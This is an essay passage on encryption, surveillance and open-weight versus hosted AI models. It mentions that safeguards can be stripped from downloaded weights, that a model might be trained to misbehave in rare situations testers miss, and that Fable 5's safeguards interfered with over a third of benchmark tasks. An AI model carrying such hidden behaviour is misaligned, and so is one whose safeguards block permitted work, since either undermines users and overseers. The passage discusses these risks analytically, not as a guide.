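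Nobody outside the agency has proved that it kept the secret number. But the network equipment maker Juniper used Dual_EC with its own constant, which intruders replaced in 2012. Juniper did not announce this until December 2015. For about three years, whoever knew the number behind the new constant could decrypt traffic that Juniper's customers thought was private. The cryptographers who opposed key escrow had warned that a second way in would attract outsiders. This case supports them better than the telephone breaches do, because the intruders had to change only one number to use the mechanism themselves.

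States could also attack the phone itself, where messages are readable. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sold governments a program called Pegasus that could take over a phone, sometimes without its owner touching anything. According to a 2016 price list, targeting ten iPhones cost $650,000, plus a $500,000 set-up fee. Researchers found Pegasus on the phones of journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians in many countries. In 2019, WhatsApp sued NSO for targeting about 1,400 of its users. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages in 2025. The judge cut this to $4 million and ordered NSO to stop attacking WhatsApp. Few of the people whose phones governments hacked could have paid for such a lawsuit themselves.

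Police targeted whole encrypted phone networks. In 2020 French investigators put malicious software on phones sold by EncroChat, a company with about 60,000 users, many of them criminals. By mid-2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted more than 6,500 arrests. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone company, ANOM, whose customers bought about 12,000 devices and sent 27 million messages. These operations show that police did not always need a law forcing companies to provide access. The operations also put everyone on the network under surveillance, which is easier to defend when nearly all the customers are criminals than it would be with WhatsApp.

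### Going dark or a golden age

In 2011 the legal scholars Peter Swire and Kenesa Ahmad answered the FBI's complaint that it was "going dark". They argued that police were living in a "golden age for surveillance", since phones now recorded people's movements, contacts and habits in far more detail than earlier detectives could get.

For several years the official numbers supported Swire and Ahmad. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) reported that state investigators had met encryption less often in 2015 than in 2014, although state courts had authorised 21 percent more wiretaps. The Washington Times (2016) added the federal cases and counted 13 in total, including 11 in which investigators could not get past the encryption. The FBI had no better figures. In The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror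 Stories* (2015), Amy Hess, a senior official, admitted that the bureau had done "a really bad job collecting empirical data". In 2018 the FBI admitted that it had greatly overstated how many locked phones it could not open.

The U.S. Courts publish wiretap figures every year, and the recent ones look very different.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Could not decipher | Undeciphered, as a share of all wiretaps |
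|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2024 | about 2,290 | 608 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

The 2015 total is the one originally reported, which the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder describes as a peak. The 2024 total is an estimate based on the percentage decreases the courts reported for 2025. None of the figures include intelligence surveillance.

Encryption was rare in American wiretaps in 2015, but within ten years it was an obstacle in more than a quarter of them. When investigators encountered it in 2025, they failed to get past it about 93 percent of the time. The 2015 figures are therefore out of date as evidence that the problem is imaginary.

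The new figures probably understate the problem in one way, because police may not apply for a wiretap they expect to be useless. That may partly explain why the number of wiretaps fell by 58 percent, though investigators may also have found cheaper evidence elsewhere. The figures exaggerate the problem in another way, because a wiretap counts as encrypted even if police also heard useful calls or already had the suspect's location and contacts. The reports do not include the number of cases that collapsed for lack of a message, which voters would need to know.

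Both descriptions are accurate, but for different people. A local detective who wants to hear two suspects talk has lost a valuable way to listen. An intelligence agency that wants to map everyone's connections has more data than ever, and has the money to break into the few phones that interest it most. Encryption therefore seems to have shifted some power from the state to the public, and some within the state from ordinary police to agencies with technical staff and large budgets.

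### Who else gained

Snowden relied on encryption. He first approached the journalist Glenn Greenwald anonymously in December 2012 and asked him to install PGP, then made a video explaining how. Greenwald found it too much trouble, so Snowden turned to the film-maker Laura Poitras, who already knew how to use it. The software protected one of the most important leaks in American history, but Greenwald nearly missed the story because it was hard to use. Many news organisations now accept tips through Signal or SecureDrop, a system that hides a source's identity. Encryption also helps dissidents, unless the government seizes their phones or recruits an informer in their group.

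Encryption helped online commerce grow, because few people would send a card number over a network that any stranger could read. Americans spent about $28 billion with online retailers in 2000 and nearly $1.2 trillion in 2024, though encryption does not explain all of that growth.

Criminals use encryption, which normally protects people's data from outsiders, to lock people out of their own files. Adam Young and Moti Yung described the method in 1996, long before it became common. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files with a fresh key, encrypts that key with the criminal's public key, and erases the unencrypted copy of the key. The victim can examine every line of the program and still not recover the files, because only the criminal has the matching private key. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid a record $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million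 in 2024. Hospitals and factories may also be unable to work for weeks, whether or not they pay.

Even so, ransomware gives little support to the view that strong encryption should have stayed scarce. Gangs would have obtained it anyway, because a gang needs only one programmer who can follow a textbook. The best defences are offline backups and prompt software patches, and police have recovered some ransoms. The FBI recovered most of the 75 bitcoin that Colonial Pipeline paid in 2021.

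Manufacturers gained control over what their customers' devices can run. The maker stores its public key in the device and signs every approved program with the secret key. The device runs only programs with a valid signature. This keeps out a lot of malware, which helps people who can't judge a program for themselves, but it also lets the manufacturer block a program that the owner wants. Apple has used such signatures to control iPhone software since it opened its App Store in 2008. In 2017 it removed apps that let people get around the government's internet censorship from its Chinese store, and said that it had to follow local law. Most owners had no other way to install them.

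Signatures also gave Apple leverage over the American government. In 2016 the FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone used by a dead gunman in San Bernardino, California. It could not install its own software to remove the limit on passcode guesses, because the phone accepted only software that Apple had signed. A judge ordered Apple to help, but Apple refused and challenged the order. The FBI then paid an outside firm to break in and dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether a government could force a company to sign such software.

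### Britain's order to Apple

The British government tried to settle a similar question in secret. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a customer's cloud backups on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read the backups. In early 2025 newspapers reported that Britain had given Apple a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. Apple withdrew the feature from British customers that February. For almost two years ministers would neither confirm nor deny that the order existed.

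The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, described Britain's dispute with Apple in its judgment of 19 November 2026 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). Foreign politicians discussed the dispute more freely than British ones. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Apple users' encrypted data. The Home Office issued another order the next month, according to the *Financial Times*. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after circumstances changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. Two members of Congress complained to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US Vice President and Attorney General but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

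The tribunal found that Britain's enemies would learn nothing from confirmation of the notice that they could not find elsewhere (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027. The notice's contents remain secret. As of 21 November, customers outside Britain could still turn the feature on (anoni.net, 2026, *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*).

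After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that decisions about public safety must be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". This is hard to fault as a principle of collective agency, but voters cannot hold a government to account for an order it will not admit to giving, and Parliament could not get an answer about this one. Apple's customers had no say either. They lost the feature because Apple chose to withdraw it rather than weaken it, and they learned why only from newspapers.

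### Scanning messages in the European Union

The European Union has debated encryption more openly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that would have included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages. A company cannot read those messages in transit, so its app would have to check them on the phone before encrypting them, a method called client-side scanning. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, the European Parliament rejected that plan, and so did the member states after years of negotiation.

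Companies in the EU may still scan messages they can already read. The temporary law allowing this lapsed on 3 April 2026. In July, the EU restored it until April 2028, and Parliament secured an exclusion for end-to-end encrypted messages, as CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* explains. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo use this permission.

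Negotiators hoped to finish a permanent law on 8 December 2026. Parliament wants to allow searches only of particular suspects, with a judge's approval, and only for images already known to the authorities. The Commission and the Council, which represents the member governments, want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) described encrypted messages as provisionally out of scope in late November. The main open questions were whether companies could also look for new images and for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, and whether a judge had to approve searches.

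A leaked text then reopened the question of encryption. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that Ireland, which chaired the Council, had proposed deleting the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning after all. Governments' representatives met on 2 December, and the talks were far from certain to end on time.

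The Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes images of child abuse, supports the law. It told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless negotiators agreed "without delay", according to *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O’Keeffe, 2026). In *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026), the former MEP and campaigner Patrick Breyer publicised an open letter opposing indiscriminate scanning that nearly 600 scientists had signed.

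Software can match known images of abuse fairly reliably, but it has to guess whether a new photograph or a conversation is abusive. A scanner that checked a billion messages a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would report 10,000 innocent messages every day, and someone would have to look at them. Requiring a judge to approve searches of particular suspects would keep that number far lower, but investigators would miss abusers whom nobody yet suspected.

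Under the Council's "voluntary" approach, Google or Meta would decide whether to search its customers' messages, and no user, voter or judge would take part in that decision. Still, the public knew roughly what each side wanted, and elected members of Parliament were taking part in the negotiations. Rudl reports that the Irish presidency was considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching party leaders directly, though it denied having contacted the leaders.

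### How little power moved

Two computer scientists who work on privacy and encryption argue that this amounts to much less than the cypherpunks promised. Arvind Narayanan (2013), in *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 1*, accepts that the "code rebels" beat the government over export controls but thinks the victory did "miserably little" for privacy. He distinguishes "cypherpunk crypto", meant as a weapon for social and political change, from "pragmatic crypto", which makes modest improvements to particular products. In *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 2* (Narayanan, 2013), he adds that cryptography has been relatively successful at improving security.

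Companies have readily spread encryption that provides security, protecting them and their users from outsiders. They have been much slower to spread methods that would give users privacy from the companies themselves. For example, an online shop and its customer both want to keep thieves from reading a card number, so the shop has good reason to pay for encryption. The customer may also want to keep the shop from recording what they buy, but the shop profits from those records.

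Phillip Rogaway (2015), in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, blames cryptographers as well as companies. He writes that "cryptography rearranges power" and considers the field's inability to deal with mass surveillance a failure. Researchers can design methods that help the weak or the powerful. One of his examples is identity-based encryption, in which a person's email address serves as their public key. Nobody has to look up a key, but a central authority creates everyone's private keys and could therefore read every message. The mathematics is excellent, but the scheme includes the kind of escrow that customers had refused in the Clipper chip.

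Both critics wrote before WhatsApp encrypted a billion people's messages, and what has happened since partly rebuts them. The best reply is about cost, a point that opponents of built-in access had already made. At NSO's 2016 price of $65,000 a phone, reading the messages of a million people would cost $65 billion. Officials can still read almost anyone's messages, but they have to choose whose, which protects the many people who would never be worth the money. Metadata is still cheap to collect, though, so the expense protects what people say much better than it hides whom they know.

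Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights campaigner, offers a political reply in Pluralistic's *The Best Defense Against Rubber-Hose Cryptanalysis* (2022). The title refers to beating someone until they reveal their key. No cipher can prevent that, so he thinks the cypherpunks were wrong to expect mathematics to replace politics. But he argues that people who can talk privately can organise, which gives them some chance of getting a government that does not beat them. On this view, encryption supports collective agency but is not enough to create it.

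Organising also takes tools that somebody else may control. During the 2019 Hong Kong protests, demonstrators could send each other encrypted messages that the police could not easily read. Many also used HKmap.live, an iPhone app that showed where the police were. After criticism in Chinese state media, Apple removed the app from its store, saying that people had used it to ambush officers. Encryption did not give the demonstrators any way to reverse that decision.

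## Open-weight models, 2023 to 2026

Apple could take HKmap.live off its store because it owned the store, but the developer of an open-weight AI model can't withdraw a copy that somebody has already downloaded. The copy needs no account or internet connection, and it keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt. Open-weight models resemble PGP in this respect. But a student could run PGP on a home computer and, with enough skill, write the next version, while no student can run the largest AI models at home or build their next versions.

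### What a download contains

A program runs a model by turning the user's text into numbers, combining them with the weights, and calculating which fragment of text, or token, should come next. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation. Anyone who has the weights can do this on their own machine, so no company sees what they ask. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples, and share the altered version if the licence allows.

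Most downloads are now of models whose training data is unavailable. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The share of downloads that were of models with available training data fell from 79 percent in 2022 to about 39 percent in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable releases and found that none provided the information about its data that the usual definition of open source requires. Someone with only a model's weights can change how it behaves but cannot trace why it behaves that way or recreate it from scratch, whereas programmers could read PGP's source code and rebuild the program from it.

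Downloading a model also doesn't give anyone the means to train its successor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. At 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate for a good AI chip, the same training would take one chip about 460 years and a thousand chips about five and a half months.

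### The computers it takes

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is much larger. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies the model, it has 2.8 trillion weights in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, since some of the numbers need more than four bits.

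K3 divides most of its weights into 896 groups called experts and uses 16 of them for each token, so it computes each token with only 104 billion weights. This saves time and electricity but not memory, because the next token may need different experts.

Dell lists a server with Nvidia's B300 chips as suitable for K3. Eight of these chips have more than two terabytes of memory in total, and a server with eight costs several hundred thousand dollars. At an assumed $5 an hour per chip, renting eight would cost $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year. Hosting companies charge $15 per million tokens of K3's output. Ignoring their charges for input, a customer would have to generate about 64 million tokens a day before renting a private server became cheaper. Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a public service. Renting 64 at the same rate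 would cost $2.8 million a year.

Smaller models need far less, as a comparison at four bits per weight shows.

| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | A server with eight data-centre chips |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Two desktop computers with 512 GB each |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | One such desktop computer |
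| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | A laptop with 32 GB |
| Median download in 2025 | 406 million | 0.2 GB | A phone |

Alex Cheema, a developer quoted by Alpha Insights, ran K2.5 on two Apple desktop computers at 24 tokens a second, faster than most people read. The pair cost roughly $20,000, which a small firm or a keen hobbyist could afford. A commenter on the online analysis *How far behind are open models?* pays for a much stronger closed model but sometimes uses Qwen3.6 27B instead, because the smaller model needs closer supervision and so helps them keep understanding their own code.

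Far more people can download the strongest open model than can run it. Everyone else still has to rent it from a host, but they can choose which one. Seven companies were selling K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day its weights came out, so a customer cut off by one could go to another.

### From Llama to Kimi K3

Meta began the spread of large open models partly by accident. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had leaked them online. That July Meta made the weights of Llama 2 public and let most businesses use them for free.

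In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which, like OpenAI's best models, worked through problems step by step before answering. R1 attracted wide attention, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used it for economically valuable work, which must be an exaggeration. Their contrast between R1 and the open models of summer 2026 is more convincing, because the newer models can do many of the programming tasks for which customers pay Anthropic.

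Alibaba published its Qwen models in many sizes, from half a billion weights to hundreds of billions, so a company could choose one to suit its hardware. Moonshot kept its first model closed. According to the technology blog Interconnected, that model attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones.

Moonshot put K3 online on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and apps, in tests by the evaluator Arena. In Moonshot's own, much longer list of results, K3 trails Fable 5 on more tests than it leads. Some of K3's wins may also be overstated. For example, it won a long programming test by 42 to 35, but Fable 5's safeguards had interfered with 35 percent of the tasks, which may have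 lowered Fable 5's score.

In August another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, *A chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Meta had kept its new model, Muse Spark, closed in April, but returned to open weights in August.

### How many months behind

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from about three to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, on an index that combines many tests. The four-month gap equalled 8 points on that index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The newest estimate is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days an open model takes to match a closed model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi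 K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Mozilla used a different measure, the length of task that a model can complete, and estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Closed models double that length about every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. Mozilla also found that open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up, but the average lag of four months that Epoch measured in 2026 was no smaller than its 2025 average.

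Other tests show longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. In spring 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). For hacking skills, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a gap of 4 to 7 months, and Barry estimates 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

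The private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work, because developers can practise for a public test and its answers sometimes end up in the training data. All these estimates leave out models that laboratories have built but not released, so the gap between the leaders' models and those the public can download is wider than estimated.

Whether a delay of a few months matters depends on the use. A company that wants cheap customer service can wait, but a bank defending itself against an attacker with a newer model may not be able to.

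### Whose models people download

In the data that Longpre and colleagues collected, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads before late 2022, but their share then fell sharply. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads of recent models and American developers had 15.8 percent, the first time China had led. Individuals with no listed affiliation had 34 percent, and international or online groups had 24 percent.

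Many of the volunteers credited with more than half of open-model downloads repackage other people's work. Three groups that mostly compress large models to fit smaller computers, or convert them for particular programs, accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads. The ranking appears to credit these copies to the groups that repackaged them, so it probably understates the share that comes from the companies that trained the originals. Repackagers give ordinary users a choice of formats, but they can only work with models that somebody else has decided to publish.

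Downloads are also a poor measure of influence. A student who tries a model once counts the same as a company that installs it for a million customers. Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that closed models had 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue, although open ones cost about a sixth as much to run. Among open models, concentration fell for years, then began rising again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen together took 14 percent of downloads.

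### Who gained

American companies gained cheap access to Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had used them without paying any Chinese developer. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a delivery company, had spent at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs on each of 25 families of Chinese models.

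Chinese developers gained customers, investors' attention and free publicity by publishing their models' weights. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because it had too few chips, but other companies could use the published weights to serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away.

Open weights let researchers examine the inside of a model. Someone using a hosted model can only send it questions and study the answers, and the company may change the model in the middle of an experiment. If the weights are available, another laboratory can repeat the experiment on exactly the same model years later.

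Open-weight models appeal to foreign governments because no other government can switch off a downloaded model. In June 2026 the US government limited two of Anthropic's best models to US citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to one of them altogether. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later. Washington has since been drafting plans to make countries choose between the American and Chinese AI camps, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), so governments that want to stay free to use either country's weights may face diplomatic consequences.

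Some of the people who benefited had never interested the large companies. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. In East Africa, farmers without a signal can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on their phones. Both cases increased collective agency as well as convenience, particularly the Māori one, where a community decided what to build and who may use it.

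### What novices could do in a laboratory

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a world in which a few people among millions could cause catastrophe by misusing a technology, so the risk from open weights depends largely on whether AI gives untrained people dangerous skills they would otherwise lack.

The best public evidence on biology comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had to work out for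 themselves how to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three tasks. The researchers had expected roughly 40 and 19 percent, respectively. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners had no way of noticing.

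AI may still have made a difference. The main result rests on only nine people who succeeded, and it is compatible with effects ranging from cutting the success rate to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have detected this only about 36 percent of the time. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. It did better at growing cells, by 69 percent to 55 percent, though chance could just about explain the difference. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, though it may have had no effect.

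The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together. That makes it more reassuring about amateurs, but it provides much less evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

The models have also improved since then. Those available when the trial began in June 2025 included OpenAI's o3, which scores about 147 on Epoch's general index. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 reached 148 in January 2026. Neither the index nor the trial is precise enough to show that K2.5 would help a beginner in a laboratory just as much, but anyone can now download a model roughly as capable overall as those the participants used, and later open models are stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

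In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel ones. If open models stay four to ten months behind closed ones and their biological skills keep pace with their other abilities, one could match Opus 5.5 between January and July 2027. Anthropic can filter what users ask Opus 5.5, but nobody could filter what they ask an equivalent model they had downloaded. CAISI has already found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison. CAISI also notes that people who host a model themselves can avoid its safeguards.

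I think this is the strongest reason to hesitate before publishing the weights of future models. It is not yet evidence that past releases were a mistake, but nobody could undo a mistaken release.

### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) examines where the models came from and whether American businesses had to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones.

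In the foreword to their joint report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee compare these models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers. Congress heard warnings about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and the government later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models will be even harder to remove because people can adapt and rename them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months.

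They also accuse Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect answers from American models and training their own models on those answers. If much of the developers' progress comes from this copying, open models partly depend on closed ones, and the gap between them could widen if American companies managed to stop it.

Their 12 recommendations include an American programme to build open models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Smalley (2026) summarises the proposals in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

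The Huawei comparison is only partly right. A telephone network depends on its manufacturer for updates and repairs, and a manufacturer with access to the equipment might be able to listen or interfere. Alibaba cannot reach the copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers. The committees accept that running models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. DoorDash also said it could switch away from most of its Chinese models. The remaining risk is that a developer has trained a model to behave badly in rare situations that testers miss. This would be very hard to rule out for any model, including an American one.

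Three companies also don't show how common the practice is. The third was Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The report calls the three "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Chinese experts who spoke to a state-run newspaper in August called the investigation politically motivated and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers (Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026)). They have an obvious interest in saying so, but a ban would certainly raise costs for companies that had to buy more expensive alternatives.

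A general ban might also fail in court. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that downloading weights may count as receiving information, which the government has much less power to restrict than a business deal. The government also cannot rely much on export rules, because they exempt published weights. Mozilla reported in September that the U.S. government had debated a ban and decided against one.

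The bill of materials seems the most useful proposal for the public, because people cannot object to a choice they don't know about. An Airbnb guest, for example, has no easy way of knowing that a Qwen model is answering.

### Who decides what comes next

Moonshot has started to ask for more in return for its weights. The 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large products display the model's name. Under K3's licence, a company that takes in more than $20 million a year, including its affiliates' revenue, needs a separate agreement to sell access to the model. According to Exploring ChatGPT, a newsletter that cites Reuters, Moonshot has sought up to 30 percent of the revenue in some of these deals. Companies can still run K3 for their own purposes without paying.

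These contracts give governments a means of control that free downloads did not. Interconnected points out that if an American host has to sign an agreement with Moonshot, officials can forbid the agreement. Most people who use K3 rent it, so moving from publishing a file to selling a service could expose them to the kind of control that open weights seemed to avoid.

Developers can also stop publishing their models. Alibaba has tried keeping the most advanced version of Qwen on its own cloud, and the House chairmen say the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's best models. People who had downloaded earlier models would still have them, but those copies would get no better unless somebody paid to improve them. Meanwhile, if closed models continued to double the length of task they can handle every 5.5 months, they would manage tasks about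 4.5 times as long after a year.

Swiss universities and a national computing centre trained a model called Apertus on public supercomputers and released the weights, training data and code, so others can check how it was made and train a successor. A public institution that answers to Swiss voters paid for the model and can decide to build another. However, the largest version of Apertus has only 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.

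## A billion users of hosted AI, 2022 to 2026

Most people who use AI do so through a hosted service and never handle the model's weights. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and had 100 million weekly users a year later. By 29 September 2026, OpenAI counted 1.2 billion across its products, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). A month later, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. The two figures overlap because many people use both companies' products. A monthly count also includes anyone who opened the app just once that month.

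Use of hosted AI has spread to poor countries but is still much heavier in rich ones. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, estimated that a tenth of the world's adults used ChatGPT by July that year, and that adoption was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. In Anthropic's 2025 figures for its own assistant, Claude, a country with 1 percent more income per person tended to have about 0.7 percent more use per person. At that rate, a country with ten times the income per person would have about five times the use per person (10^0.7).

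Nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, and well-educated people in professional jobs were the most likely to use it for work. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily.

Few users pay. Early in 2026, when ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers, or about one in 18. It also said a trial of advertising was already earning at a rate of more than $100 million a year, so advertisers now cover part of the cost of serving users who don't subscribe.

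### Who sets the terms

OpenAI decides how much AI customers get at each price. In September 2026 it introduced a $500 plan with 25 times the usage of its Plus plan, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's developer conference. Plus has long cost $20 a month, so heavy users get no discount, but those who can spend $500 can use 25 times as much AI. OpenAI also announced "dots", agents that keep working while their owner is away, and offered them first to customers on two of its more expensive plans. A new setting runs the GPT-6 Astra model up to eight times faster for six times the price. Another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), carried a headline complaining that OpenAI had also halved usage quotas.

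A company can also withdraw something people rely on. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT the same day, including GPT-4o, which some users had come to regard as a friend. Their protests led OpenAI to restore it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That was probably several hundred thousand people. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, they could have kept using it.

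The operator also decides how long to keep conversations, unless a court orders otherwise. In August 2025 Anthropic asked people with personal Claude accounts whether it could train models on their chats, with the setting on by default. It would keep new conversations for up to five years if they agreed and for 30 days if they refused. Earlier that year, the judge in *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI had ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted. The order covered new conversations until late September, and the judge denied users' requests to join the case.

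Each company decides which uses of its AI to permit and can close the account of anyone who breaks its rules. This power can protect other people, for instance when a company catches a customer planning a fraud. A government can also use this power by telling the company whom to exclude.

An unhappy user's main remedy is to leave, which is fairly easy because rival assistants do similar things and have free versions. But people leave one at a time, and a company with a billion users can lose many of them without serious harm.

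Regulators have sometimes won changes that no single customer could have negotiated. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, partly because OpenAI had not explained its legal basis for training on people's personal data. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with a clearer privacy notice, an age check, and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Italians benefited because Europe already had a privacy law and officials to enforce it.

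### Whether access helps students

People have long hoped that AI could provide personal tutoring, and researchers have tested it in ordinary classrooms with random assignment. Three trials reported in 2026 had different results, measured in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' scores vary.

The most encouraging result came from Sierra Leone, where Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI studied 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). Within each school and grade, they randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned every lesson, pairs of students shared a device, and the teacher then led a discussion. Teachers in both groups received the same training. An outside firm scored the tests without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

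Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 SD more, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The uncertainty is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Stronger students gained more, although the researchers say they wanted weaker students to gain more. If the relationship is linear, a student who began 1 SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and one who began 1 SD below gained only about 0.06 SD.

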